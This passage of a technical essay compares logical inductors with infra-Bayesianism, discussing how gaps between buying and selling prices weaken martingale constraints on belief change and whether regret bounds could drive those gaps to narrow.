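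One difficulty is that a gap between an agent's buying and selling prices weakens the constraints on how her beliefs may change. An agent with a single price for a ticket violates the martingale property if she is certain that the price will rise from $0.50 today to $0.70 tomorrow. Suppose instead that she buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.60 today, and is certain that she will buy at $0.55 and sell at $0.85 tomorrow. The midpoint also rises from $0.50 to $0.70, but a bookie who buys from her today at $0.60 and sells back tomorrow at $0.55 loses 5 cents, so the midpoint doesn't have to satisfy the martingale property.

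In the extreme case, an agent never pays anything for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and never sells one for less than $1. No bookie can take her money, however long he trades with her, even if she never learns anything. A combined theory therefore needs some reason other than avoiding exploitation for the gap between her buying and selling prices to narrow.

Regret could provide one. An agent who refuses every bet has high regret if one of her hypotheses guarantees that the even bits are 0 and someone keeps selling tickets on them for 80 cents. A regret bound also doesn't specify how she changes her beliefs. The policy for the two buttons met its bound by keeping a running total, and the algorithm in Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does. Demski's complaint about the update rule is therefore weaker if we take low regret, rather than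 the rule, as the core of infra-Bayesianism.

But regret bounds of this kind measure how well an agent learns from the results of its actions. They don't determine how much the gap on a mathematical claim should narrow after an hour of thought, or when thinking for another hour is worthwhile. A combined theory would have to specify both, along with which traders count and how quickly the agent learns.

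A combined approach would also have to define what the prices mean. In a logical inductor, a price is the same for every trader, whereas an infra-Bayesian's valuations depend partly on its goals, so two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence might post different prices.
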